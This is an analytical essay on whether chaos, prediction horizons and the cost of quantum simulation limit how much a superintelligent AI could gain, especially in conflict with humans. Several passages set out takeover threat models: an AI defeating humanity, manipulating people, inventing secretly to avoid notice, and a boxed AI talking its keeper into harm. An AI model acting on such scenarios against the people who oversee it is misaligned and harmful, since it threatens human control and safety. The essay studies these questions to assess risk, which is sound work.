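# Limits to machine intelligence from the complexity of the world, and what human limits imply about superhuman skill in conflict

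## What is in dispute, and what would count as a limit on intelligence?

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how much a machine could gain by being far more intelligent than any human. Some expect the gain to be enormous. The most famous picture behind that expectation comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could see the future as clearly as the past. If the world is that predictable, more intelligence should keep helping, in both science and war. Critics make two claims against this view, and a person can hold either without the other.

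One claim is that the world in general is so chaotic, so hard to compute or so poorly observed that a greater intelligence would have little left to gain. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence wrote in 2016 that there is normally a point in time beyond which the future becomes too misty to compute, and that more computing power does not help there. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes Lawrence at length before disagreeing.

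The other claim is about conflict. Clever people often lose fights, wars and elections. In a 2016 talk, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski said that the physicist Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. Some people conclude from human experience that superhuman skill in conflict is unlikely, and others that it would hardly matter, because strength and luck decide the outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, disagrees. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that the abilities that make humans better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators must have evolved for quite different problems. Such general abilities seem useful for strategy and invention, and so for winning conflicts. This is a reason to expect some advantage,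 but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be.

### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Testing either claim requires a definition of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, define it by the work it does, much as a physicist calls both a rocket motor and a hamster's muscles engines. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides that work into predicting the world and steering it toward chosen outcomes. Systems that have little in common with a brain can do either kind of work. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmating its opponent.

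Prediction has an objective score, which shows what a limit on intelligence would look like. Suppose that the evidence, used perfectly, supports an 80 percent chance of rain. If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to whatever then happens, an honest forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A false claim of certainty averages 0.8, so forecasters learn to exaggerate. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability makes honesty the best strategy. The honest forecast then averages about −0.50 (in natural logarithms), a claim of 95 percent averages −0.64, and a claim of certainty scores negative infinity on the one day in five that stays dry.

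No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to score better than −0.50 on that evidence. For a fair coin, the best possible average score is −0.69, which a child can get by answering "fifty-fifty". To do better, a forecaster has to find more evidence, and an intelligent agent can look for it.

Steering has no such universal score, because it depends on the destination, and two equally skilled generals can want opposite things. Its results also depend on what the agent has to work with. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects to Yudkowsky and Soares that intelligence is not the same as power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies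 and brains as their distant ancestors, and owe their far greater power to knowledge and tools.

Superintelligence means, roughly, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Fitch quotes back to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, set a higher bar, a mind with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. Their definition is useful for finding limits because any problem that such a mind can't solve is also beyond every lesser one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes something weaker in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Narayanan and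 Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

### Ceiling, headroom and diminishing returns

The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance that any mind could reach with given information, time and resources. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. Showing that a task has a ceiling does not show that it has no headroom. For example, if two tasks each have a ceiling of 100, and the best humans score 95 on the first and 40 on the second, a perfect mind could add 5 points on the first and 60 on the second.

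*Diminishing returns* means that each further increase in intelligence improves results by less than the one before. This can happen whether or not there is a ceiling. The table below adds a third invented task, scored on an open-ended scale, and treats intelligence as if one number could measure it.

| Intelligence (best human = 1) | Ceiling 100, humans at 95 | Ceiling 100, humans at 40 | No ceiling, humans at 40 |
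|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 85 | 60 |
| 8 | 99.4 | 92.5 | 70 |
| 16 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 80 |

Returns diminish in every column. On the task without a ceiling, raising intelligence by one unit, from 1 to 2, adds ten points, while adding ten points from a starting level of 8 takes eight more units. The score still never stops rising. On the task where humans start at 40 under a ceiling of 100, the first doubling adds 30 points, six times the most that can be gained on the task where they start at 95. We can therefore conclude little about superintelligence from diminishing returns unless we also know how fast they diminish and where humans are on the curve.

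Heninger and Johnson have a set of real examples. They are the primary authors of AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which compares three games:

- **Tic-tac-toe.** Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Humans are at the ceiling and headroom is zero.
- **Chess.** The best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997, so humans were plainly well below the ceiling.
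- **Pinball.** Once the ball bounces more than a few times before returning to the flippers, nobody can plan the next shot, because tiny differences in its path grow with every bounce. The ceiling on planning is low for any mind.

Chess allows a rough measurement of how far skill can exceed the human best. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating ever as Magnus Carlsen's 2882 and puts the best programs above 3600. If the two scales are comparable (this is approximate, since humans and programs mostly play among themselves), the standard rating formula gives the program about 0.98 points per game against Carlsen at his peak, counting a draw as half a point. The room for improvement over human play could be larger still, since nobody knows how perfect play would rate. The human record alone could not have revealed this gap, because the world champion's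 play was the best chess known before strong programs existed.

A limit on how well a machine can predict events need not limit its ability to achieve its goals to the same degree, so it matters how the task is described. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball is hopeless, but AI Impacts notes that a machine could still beat a human by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board.

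### Why conflict adds a relative question

Unlike most work, which is judged by how good the result is, a conflict is decided by whose result is better. This changes what we can conclude from a limit on intelligence.

A small absolute advantage can decide a contest. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the examples of a horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second and a shipping firm with a profit margin of only a few percent, which gains a great deal by trimming 1 or 2 percent of waste. Small advantages also add up. Gwern calculates that a 2016 chess program rated 3358 would have an expected score of 94 percent per game against Carlsen at his peak. If every game is treated as a win or a loss, that gives the program about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Many real conflicts offer fewer fair repetitions than a chess match, and chance matters more when there is only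 one round.

A ceiling that nobody can beat, on the other hand, limits both sides. A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe against a careful ten-year-old would draw every game. If the ceiling is low because the future is unpredictable, neither the AI nor the people trying to stop it can foresee events, and the outcome depends on other things, such as speed, numbers or weapons. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making a similar point, that robots bent on defeating humanity would only need heuristics that are better than ours, even if imperfect, and would not need to solve every hard problem.

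A sceptic about AI takeover therefore has to show not only that intelligence has a limit, but also either that humans are already close to it in the skills that decide conflicts, or that chance and resources far outweigh whatever gap remains. Sotala makes a version of this point about prediction, arguing that real limits do not imply that humans are anywhere near them.

Researchers also disagree about whom the AI would be fighting. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares liken the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Barak and Edelman reject this comparison in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), because humans would have AI tools of their own. If those tools raised human performance from 40 to 90 on a task with a maximum score of 100, an AI could outscore humans by at most 10 points instead of 60. AI Impacts doubts that the tools would raise human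 performance enough, since humans are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

### Five things that hold intelligence back

Amodei's essay has the most convenient classification of the different kinds of proposed limits. Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei similarly asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and gives five answers.

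The *speed of the outside world* matters because cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The *need for data* is clear in particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. *Intrinsic complexity* covers chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, where even vastly more computing power extends a forecast only slightly. *Constraints from humans* include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. *Physical laws* forbid travel faster than light and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

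Amodei expects these constraints to loosen at different rates. They hold intelligence back heavily in the short run, but over time it "increasingly routes around" them. For example, researchers find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or help to improve the trial system. Physical laws stay absolute and chaos remains, though Amodei thinks new techniques can overcome much of the complexity in biology. His main example is CRISPR. Biologists first reported the repeated bacterial DNA sequences behind it in 1987, but turned them into a general gene-editing tool only in 2012. Amodei thinks this 25-year delay suggests a shortage of insight more than of data. The case is less clear than that, because the first experiment showing that the sequences help bacteria fight off viruses came only in 2007. The essay's further estimate, that more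 talent could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more, is an informed guess.

Two of the factors apply differently in a conflict. Amodei's constraints from humans assume an AI that does not want to break laws or hurt people, and he explicitly treats an AI without such scruples as a separate discussion. Time also matters more, because a way around a bottleneck that takes ten years to build is fine for curing a disease but may be useless to an attacker whom others are trying to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the obstacles than Amodei does. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them just by improving its own design.

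### Who holds what

The doubters give different reasons. Lawrence points to uncertainty that builds up over time, and the technologist Ramez Naam to the steeply rising difficulty of designing smarter minds. Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to lose much of its value in long-range strategy. Heninger draws on chaos theory, while titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, points to the amount of computation needed to simulate matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think that humans are already near the limit in forecasting elections and in persuading people to act against their own interests. On the other side, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity outright. Gwern and Sotala make the narrower claim that the known limits do not rule out an AI far more capable than humans.

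Most of the sceptics accept that AI will surpass humans at many tasks. Barak and Edelman say they are not "AI skeptics" and expect machines to overtake people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not directly cover war.

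## How far ahead can any mind predict a chaotic world?

The argument from chaos has the firmest mathematics of all the arguments for a low ceiling on machine intelligence, and it applies even to a mind with unlimited computing power. Laplace's imagined intellect could predict the whole future only because it knew the present exactly. Real minds know the present approximately, so their predictions of a chaotic system stay roughly right only for a while.

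### How errors set a horizon

Take two copies of a system that start almost alike, a small distance d₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, the gap grows on average as

d(t) = d₀ × e^(Lt)

where L, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The Lyapunov time, 1/L, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. A forecast stops being useful once its error reaches some size D that the forecaster can't tolerate. Setting d(t) equal to D and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

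T = ln(D/d₀) / L

How far ahead a forecast can reach grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the starting measurements, so better measurement extends it little. If errors double every day, roughly as they do in today's weather forecasts, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds 3.3 days. A thousandfold improvement adds 10 days, and a millionfold improvement adds 20.

A more intelligent forecaster can shrink d₀ by designing better instruments or by getting more out of the same observations. It can also build a more accurate model, which matters because the formula assumes a perfect one. But L belongs to the system, and no amount of thought changes it unless the thinker also intervenes. (This limit comes from missing information, unlike computational irreducibility, the idea that some systems can't be predicted faster than they run even from perfect data.)

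The word "chaotic" means little without a timescale. AI Impacts gives a Lyapunov time of less than a second for chaos in neurons. If the slow churning of the Earth's mantle is chaotic at all, AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be under 100,000 years, so that chaos is no obstacle to human planning.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyses pinball on an idealised table with no slope or friction. The ball bounces among three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of at least s = 5 cm between them. A ball whose path would pass a distance b to one side of a disk's centre strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A tiny error db in that distance changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and changes the direction in which the ball leaves by twice that. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error in its position is at least 2s × dθ. Since cos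 θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2s/R) × db, or five times the original error.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. In 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it.

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
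|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.7 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres (rough quantum limit) | 22 |

Each of the first two steps down the table is a thousandfold gain in precision, and each buys about four more bounces.

Heninger overstates the quantum limit in writing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle limits how precisely an object's position and momentum can both be defined, and for something as heavy as a pinball that limit is extremely fine. An 80-gram ball moving at about a metre per second could have a position defined to roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which moves the quantum limit on prediction from 12 bounces to about 22. Atomic size is still a sensible practical limit, because the ball and the disks consist of jostling atoms. The correction also illustrates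 Heninger's main point, since ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces.

A fully quantum calculation would not help either. Heninger argues that the wave describing the ball spreads at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. After about a dozen bounces, a wave that started the size of an atom covers almost the whole table, so it gives only the probability of finding the ball at any given place.

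### Weather, the measured case

Meteorologists have studied prediction horizons for sixty years. Their traditional limit of about two weeks is often credited to Edward Lorenz, whose work in the 1960s made chaos famous. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the figure came from an early computer model of the global atmosphere, along with an estimate that errors double every five days. At that rate, errors grow sevenfold in two weeks. Halving the starting error would have added another five days, so the original limit depended on the quality of the measurements and was not yet an absolute barrier.

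In 1969, Lorenz gave the reason to suspect a real barrier to prediction. Air moves on many scales at once, from gusts to weather systems the size of continents, and errors grow fastest on the smallest scales before spreading to larger ones. If an error needs six days for the last step up to the largest scale, three days for the step before that, one and a half for the one before that, and so on, the total never exceeds 12 days, however small the scale on which the error begins. This limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Where it applies, the horizon formula overestimates how far ahead prediction is possible, because the growth rate L rises as the error shrinks.

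Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this barrier in a conventional physics-based model. They ran it many times from nearly identical starting states, shrinking the differences from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. The first tenfold reduction lengthened the forecasts as the simple formula predicts. Further reductions helped less and less, and the forecast horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. In the most detailed version of the model, the squared differences in wind caused by the smallest disturbances grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly around storms and heavy rain.

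Weather forecasts have kept improving within whatever limit exists. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* puts the present range at about 14 days, and says that forecasters can now predict hurricanes up to eight days ahead, which seemed impossible a few decades ago. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of simulations nearer ten days. They note that progress looks linear over time, and guess that forecasters have been using exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder. That pattern would fit logarithmic returns to computing power.

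Machine learning has changed how forecasts are made more than how far ahead they reach. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, and they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Experts had long doubted that this could work. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. People took this as a limit on any forecast made from past data, but it applied only to the method of searching the archive for a day that closely resembles today. Neural networks instead learn patterns that carry over from one place and time to another.

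Selz and Craig tested six of these models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in two cases vanished when the model ran on a different kind of processor.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the AI models' accuracy and their lack of a butterfly effect to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without the fast-growing errors that small motions produce. In a simplified mathematical system, networks trained on complete data behaved more like the system itself but forecast the large scales about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, an AI model that comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The version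 that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0. Some of that drop may come from running the network 24 times as often, which lets more of its own errors accumulate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tests four recent AI models, recommends better physical constraints for future ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are less sure that forecasters should want more realism if it makes forecasts less accurate.

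### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecasts. The final changes were about as large as typical errors in measuring the atmosphere.

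The adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error at ten days, and every one of the 732 improved by at least 77 percent. For 61 cases, the researchers made the adjustments over 32 days with more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required data on the later weather. Similarly, someone with a perfect model of a pinball table who watches a ball through 12 bounces can work out where it started to within an atom's width, but that doesn't help predict the next ball. The result still bears on the limit of prediction because, on the traditional view, disturbances far too small for GraphCast to represent should have made the real weather diverge from any path the model could follow well before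 a month was out. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly.

*30 day forecast*, a news story in *Science* (Voosen, 2025), reports that experts doubt the adjusted starting states are the true ones. The adjustments might instead compensate for GraphCast's own flaws, and the 2025 study contains evidence of this. At four days, the adjusted states cut GraphCast's error by 62 percent, but the same states cut Pangu-Weather's error by only 21 percent. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable than AI models on this question.

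The same two researchers have since weakened their own case. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. A correction with only 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of a percent as many as GraphCast has, also cut the ten-day error by 86 percent. If changing the model works as well as changing the weather it starts from, a good fit can't show which of the two was wrong. They now say that their 30-day result is less certain evidence of a longer natural limit, and ask: "Where does meaningful shadowing end and overfitting begin?" (Shadowing means staying close to the real weather.)

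Some of the improvement looks real. A further test kept only the changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. These changes cut the ten-day error by 31 percent in GraphCast and 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, though the two models may share some mistakes.

Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth get a much higher figure by setting aside the growth of small errors. Sunlight constantly brings energy into the atmosphere with random quantum details that nobody can know. They argue that all predictability must be gone once this energy has replaced the atmosphere's original energy, which takes about 129 days. Physics World presents this as an upper limit, and the argument includes no method for forecasting nearly that far ahead.

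It is therefore uncertain how much further ahead weather forecasts could reach. Today's AI models have a horizon of about nine days, and Vonich and Hakim's best case, by the same standard, is roughly three times as long. If Selz and Craig are right, the remaining gain is only a few days. They measure the horizon differently, so the comparison is loose. In either case, a superintelligence could not predict in January whether it will rain on a given afternoon in July.

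### Can anyone simulate a person?

Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, also apply chaos theory to the human brain, which matters more for conflict than pinball or rain does. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically under some conditions but not others. They conclude that wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

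One second is too strict a limit, because a forecast can last for many Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is one second and the copy starts out accurate to one part in a million, it will match the original for ln(1,000,000), or about 14, seconds. To match it for an hour, the copy would have to start out accurate to about one part in 10¹⁵⁶³, which no conceivable instrument could achieve. The conclusion still holds for anything longer than a short exchange of words.

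It is unclear how much of human behaviour chaos makes unpredictable. Chaos in individual neurons is the best-supported part of the argument. Recordings of electrical activity across the whole brain look unpredictable, but researchers can seldom tell whether they are seeing chaos or noise. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. It may amplify disturbances from atoms up to actions, or it may average them out somewhere in between. Heninger and Johnson say that these questions are partly unsolved. They think it is likely that chaos makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but only plausible that some human abilities depend on it. The second idea is a conjecture, based on the reasoning that evolution would have removed so much chaos from brains if it were useless.

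Much of what people do is predictable, as AI Impacts accepts. Most employees will turn up for work on Monday, whatever their individual neurons do. Some behaviour may depend on parts of the brain that are not chaotic at the time, or on averages that stay stable. People also predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains are alike. AI Impacts suggests that such rules of thumb could outperform a detailed simulation when predicting more than a second ahead, much as historical averages beat a weather model more than ten days ahead.

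AI Impacts also infers that people may be hard to manipulate. A manipulator might simulate the victim, try thousands of remarks on the simulation and pick the one with the best result. Chaos rules this out if the plan depends on predicting the victim's exact replies throughout a long conversation. But a manipulator who only needs a remark to work more often than not can use a rougher model, as advertisers and swindlers already do. AI Impacts admits that it has not checked its view against the obvious evidence of how well humans have managed to brainwash each other.

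### Planning without long forecasts

Heninger concludes from pinball that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. His own description of expert players is the best evidence against this. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim at a ramp that scores points and brings the ball straight back, so the long chaotic sequence of bounces never happens. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game", but that wouldn't matter to an AI trying to win.

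Designers also make the world more predictable, on a larger scale. Engineers run machinery on tracks, and city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to prefer a less chaotic world, since planning is easier in one.

When chaos can't be avoided, frequent correction can often replace a long forecast. A device could measure the pinball's position to within 0.1 millimetres and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre on the way to the next disk, where the device would measure and correct it again. The device could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely while forecasting only one bounce ahead. The nudges can be tiny, because the sensitivity that spoils long forecasts also magnifies the effect of each nudge. People use the same kind of feedback to balance a broom upright on one hand.

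Controlling a chaotic system, however, requires constant access, sensors and reactions faster than the errors grow, and enough force to make corrections. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather a little, for example by seeding clouds, but that steering it would mean adjusting the inputs every day. In a conflict, the other side can cut off the controller's access or counter its corrections. An AI that depends on feedback is therefore easier to interrupt than one that could start a perfect plan and leave it to run.

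A forecaster often doesn't need to know exactly what will happen. A casino can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but on a wheel with one zero it keeps an average of 1/37 of the money staked. Heninger and Johnson agree that simple chaotic systems have predictable statistics, and that a superintelligence might be better than humans at finding them. They make exceptions for systems whose odds drift unpredictably and for systems that can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. Politics and war may well have both problems, and how far anyone can forecast them has to be measured.

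Good plans also allow for surprises. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working. If every step has to work the first time, the whole plan succeeds about 12 percent of the time. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, the figure rises to 82 percent. The second planner does better without seeing any further into the future, because its plan doesn't need every guess to be right.

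Humans have built cities and flown to the Moon in a chaotic world, so chaos by itself does not prevent effective planning. It is a reason to doubt superhuman ability only if humans have already found most of the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory provides no evidence that they have. Weather forecasting provides some evidence that they haven't, because neural networks found useful patterns in decades of records that human experts already had.

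No mind, however intelligent, could carry out a plan that depends on predicting a long chain of reactions exactly, with no chance to correct it once it has begun, because the precision needed at the start grows exponentially with the length of the chain. AI Impacts describes a story about such a plan, in which an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, the keeper then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and a long series of such reactions leads to factories building weapons to kill everyone. AI Impacts has heard this story only in conversation and says that few people's fears depend on it. An AI that could keep watching people and adjust what it told them would not need such a chain.

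## Can a better mind calculate how matter behaves at the quantum scale and skip the experiments?

Chaos limits prediction because nobody can measure the present exactly. In a 2023 essay, the computational physicist titotal raised a different problem: calculating how a material behaves can take too long to be feasible, even when physicists know the laws and the material's exact make-up.

The difficulty matters in a conflict because calculation is fast and private. An AI that could calculate how any new material or machine would behave could invent things using only the computers it already had. If it has to run experiments, it needs equipment, supplies and probably people, and somebody may notice.

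The essay's test case is calculating a material's *band gap*. Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, and in a semiconductor or insulator, the band gap is the width of a range of energies that no electron can have. It sets the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. Suppose an AI receives the crystal structure and chemical make-up of a material it has never seen and must calculate the band gap to within 1 percent. According to titotal, no current method can guarantee that accuracy in any practical amount of time.

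### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

In principle, everything follows from the Schrödinger equation. For N electrons, in units that make the constants disappear, it is

[ −½ Σ ∇ᵢ² + Σ V(rᵢ) + Σ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ| ] Ψ = E Ψ

The first sum is the electrons' energy of motion, the second is their attraction to the nuclei, and the third is the repulsion between every pair of electrons. E is the total energy. The wavefunction Ψ gives the likelihood of every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Physicists could solve the equation for one electron at a time if not for the third sum, which makes the likely position of each electron depend on the positions of all the others.

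Storing Ψ as a table quickly becomes impossible as electrons are added. With 10 grid points along each of the three dimensions of space, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, so its table has 1,000 numbers. A table for two electrons has a million. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons (11 from sodium and 17 from chlorine), so its table would have 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, and counting each distinct arrangement only once reduces the total to about 10⁶², which is still far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

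The essay's next example overstates the number of electrons in titanium dioxide. It uses 1,000 per repeating cell, which would require a table of 10³⁰⁰⁰ numbers. Rutile, the most common form, has two titanium and four oxygen atoms per cell, which makes 76 electrons and a table of 10²²⁸ numbers. The argument still holds, because even the smaller table could never exist.

However, these figures apply only to writing out the answer as a full table. A sine wave sampled at a million points also fills a table with a million entries, but a short formula gives all of them. The wavefunctions of real materials might have short descriptions too, at least approximate ones.

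### What physicists calculate instead

The most popular shortcut is *density functional theory*. In 1964, Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how much of the electron cloud is at each point. On the grid above, describing the density takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. But nobody knows the exact formula for one term in the energy, the *exchange–correlation functional*, which covers the subtler ways in which electrons stay apart.

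The simplest guess, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each point as if the electrons around it were spread evenly. It is fast, but its band gaps are about 50 percent too small, according to *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025). A more accurate method, GW, also calculates how the surrounding electrons rearrange and partly screen each electron from the rest.

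The number of operations in LDA grows roughly as N³, because the program compares every pair of electron orbitals across a grid that grows with the material. Conventional GW combines pairs of orbitals at pairs of points, which takes about N⁴ operations. To illustrate the difference, titotal ignores any other difference in speed between the methods and imagines a 128-core computer that needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 outer electrons.

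| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW misses the 1 percent target. The essay's evidence comes from *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*, a 2006 paper in which van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev compare an improved version of GW with experiment. Their version comes close for most materials, but by titotal's reading of the results, it is off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 11 percent for zinc oxide and 8 percent for diamond.

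Some of that error comes from the treatment of the nuclei rather than the electrons. As van Schilfgaarde and colleagues explain, their calculation holds the nuclei still, whereas real nuclei vibrate even at absolute zero. In diamond this vibration lowers the gap by about 0.3 electronvolts (eV). Diamond's measured gap is 5.5 eV, so an 8 percent error is 0.44 eV, and about two thirds of that comes from the vibration, which the physicists knowingly left out.

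### How firm are these limits?

The 19,000-year estimate was already out of date when titotal wrote the essay. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation published in 2018 that handled 10,976 electrons in under 2,000 core-hours. On the essay's 128 cores, that would take about 16 hours, roughly a ten-millionth of the time given in the table. The method samples random mixtures of orbitals and averages the results, much as a pollster samples voters, instead of adding up every pair. A larger material doesn't need a larger sample, so computing time grows only slightly faster than N. Using about 1,000 graphics processors, Thomas and colleagues have since handled 35,144 electrons in minutes, with a sampling error below 0.03 eV.

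The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the method finds a few chosen energies and not the full set. But there are also ways to avoid N⁴ scaling without random sampling. *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces computation by describing electrons with functions concentrated around individual atoms. Its results closely match the conventional ones, and it already needs less computation for some materials with fewer than 100 atoms. The N⁴ scaling was a property of the usual algorithm, and human researchers found ways to avoid it.

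Accuracy has improved much less than speed. Großmann and colleagues compared calculated and measured band gaps for 94 materials. The best GW variant had an average error of 0.30 eV, compared with 0.58 and 0.82 eV for two leading density functionals. For a material with a gap of 3 eV, the essay's 1 percent would be 0.03 eV, a tenth of the best variant's average error. That variant calculates diamond's gap as 5.64 eV, within 3 percent of experiment, but only because two errors in opposite directions nearly cancel.

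However, calculations are now good enough to catch mistakes in experiments. For beryllium selenide, one laboratory had reported a band gap of 5.5 eV, while the calculation gave 3.98 eV. A later measurement found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV, and Großmann and colleagues think the earlier one had measured a different, larger gap in the same material. They suspect that surface contamination explains a similar discrepancy for barium oxide. In such cases a good calculation is more useful than another reading from the same instrument, although it took other measurements to settle which value was right.

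### A proof of hardness, and what it covers

In titotal's view, there is a hard mathematical limit to how accurately anyone can calculate quantum behavior in finite time. Any given computer must have such a limit, but nobody knows where it lies. In the strongest relevant theorem, Schuch and Verstraete proved that the general problem of interacting electrons is probably too hard even for quantum computers (*Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, 2007).

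The proof starts with a grid of tiny interacting magnets. Earlier work had shown that finding the lowest energy of such a grid is as hard as any problem in a class called QMA, whose solutions a quantum computer could check quickly but probably couldn't find quickly. The proof replaces each complicated interaction with simpler ones by adding an extra magnet in a strong field, through which its two neighbours affect each other. Repeating this leads to a standard model of electrons hopping between the sites of a lattice, with a separately chosen magnetic field at every site. With an efficient formula for the exact exchange–correlation functional, an ordinary computer could find the lowest energy of this model. If QMA problems are as hard as experts believe, no efficient formula works for every case.

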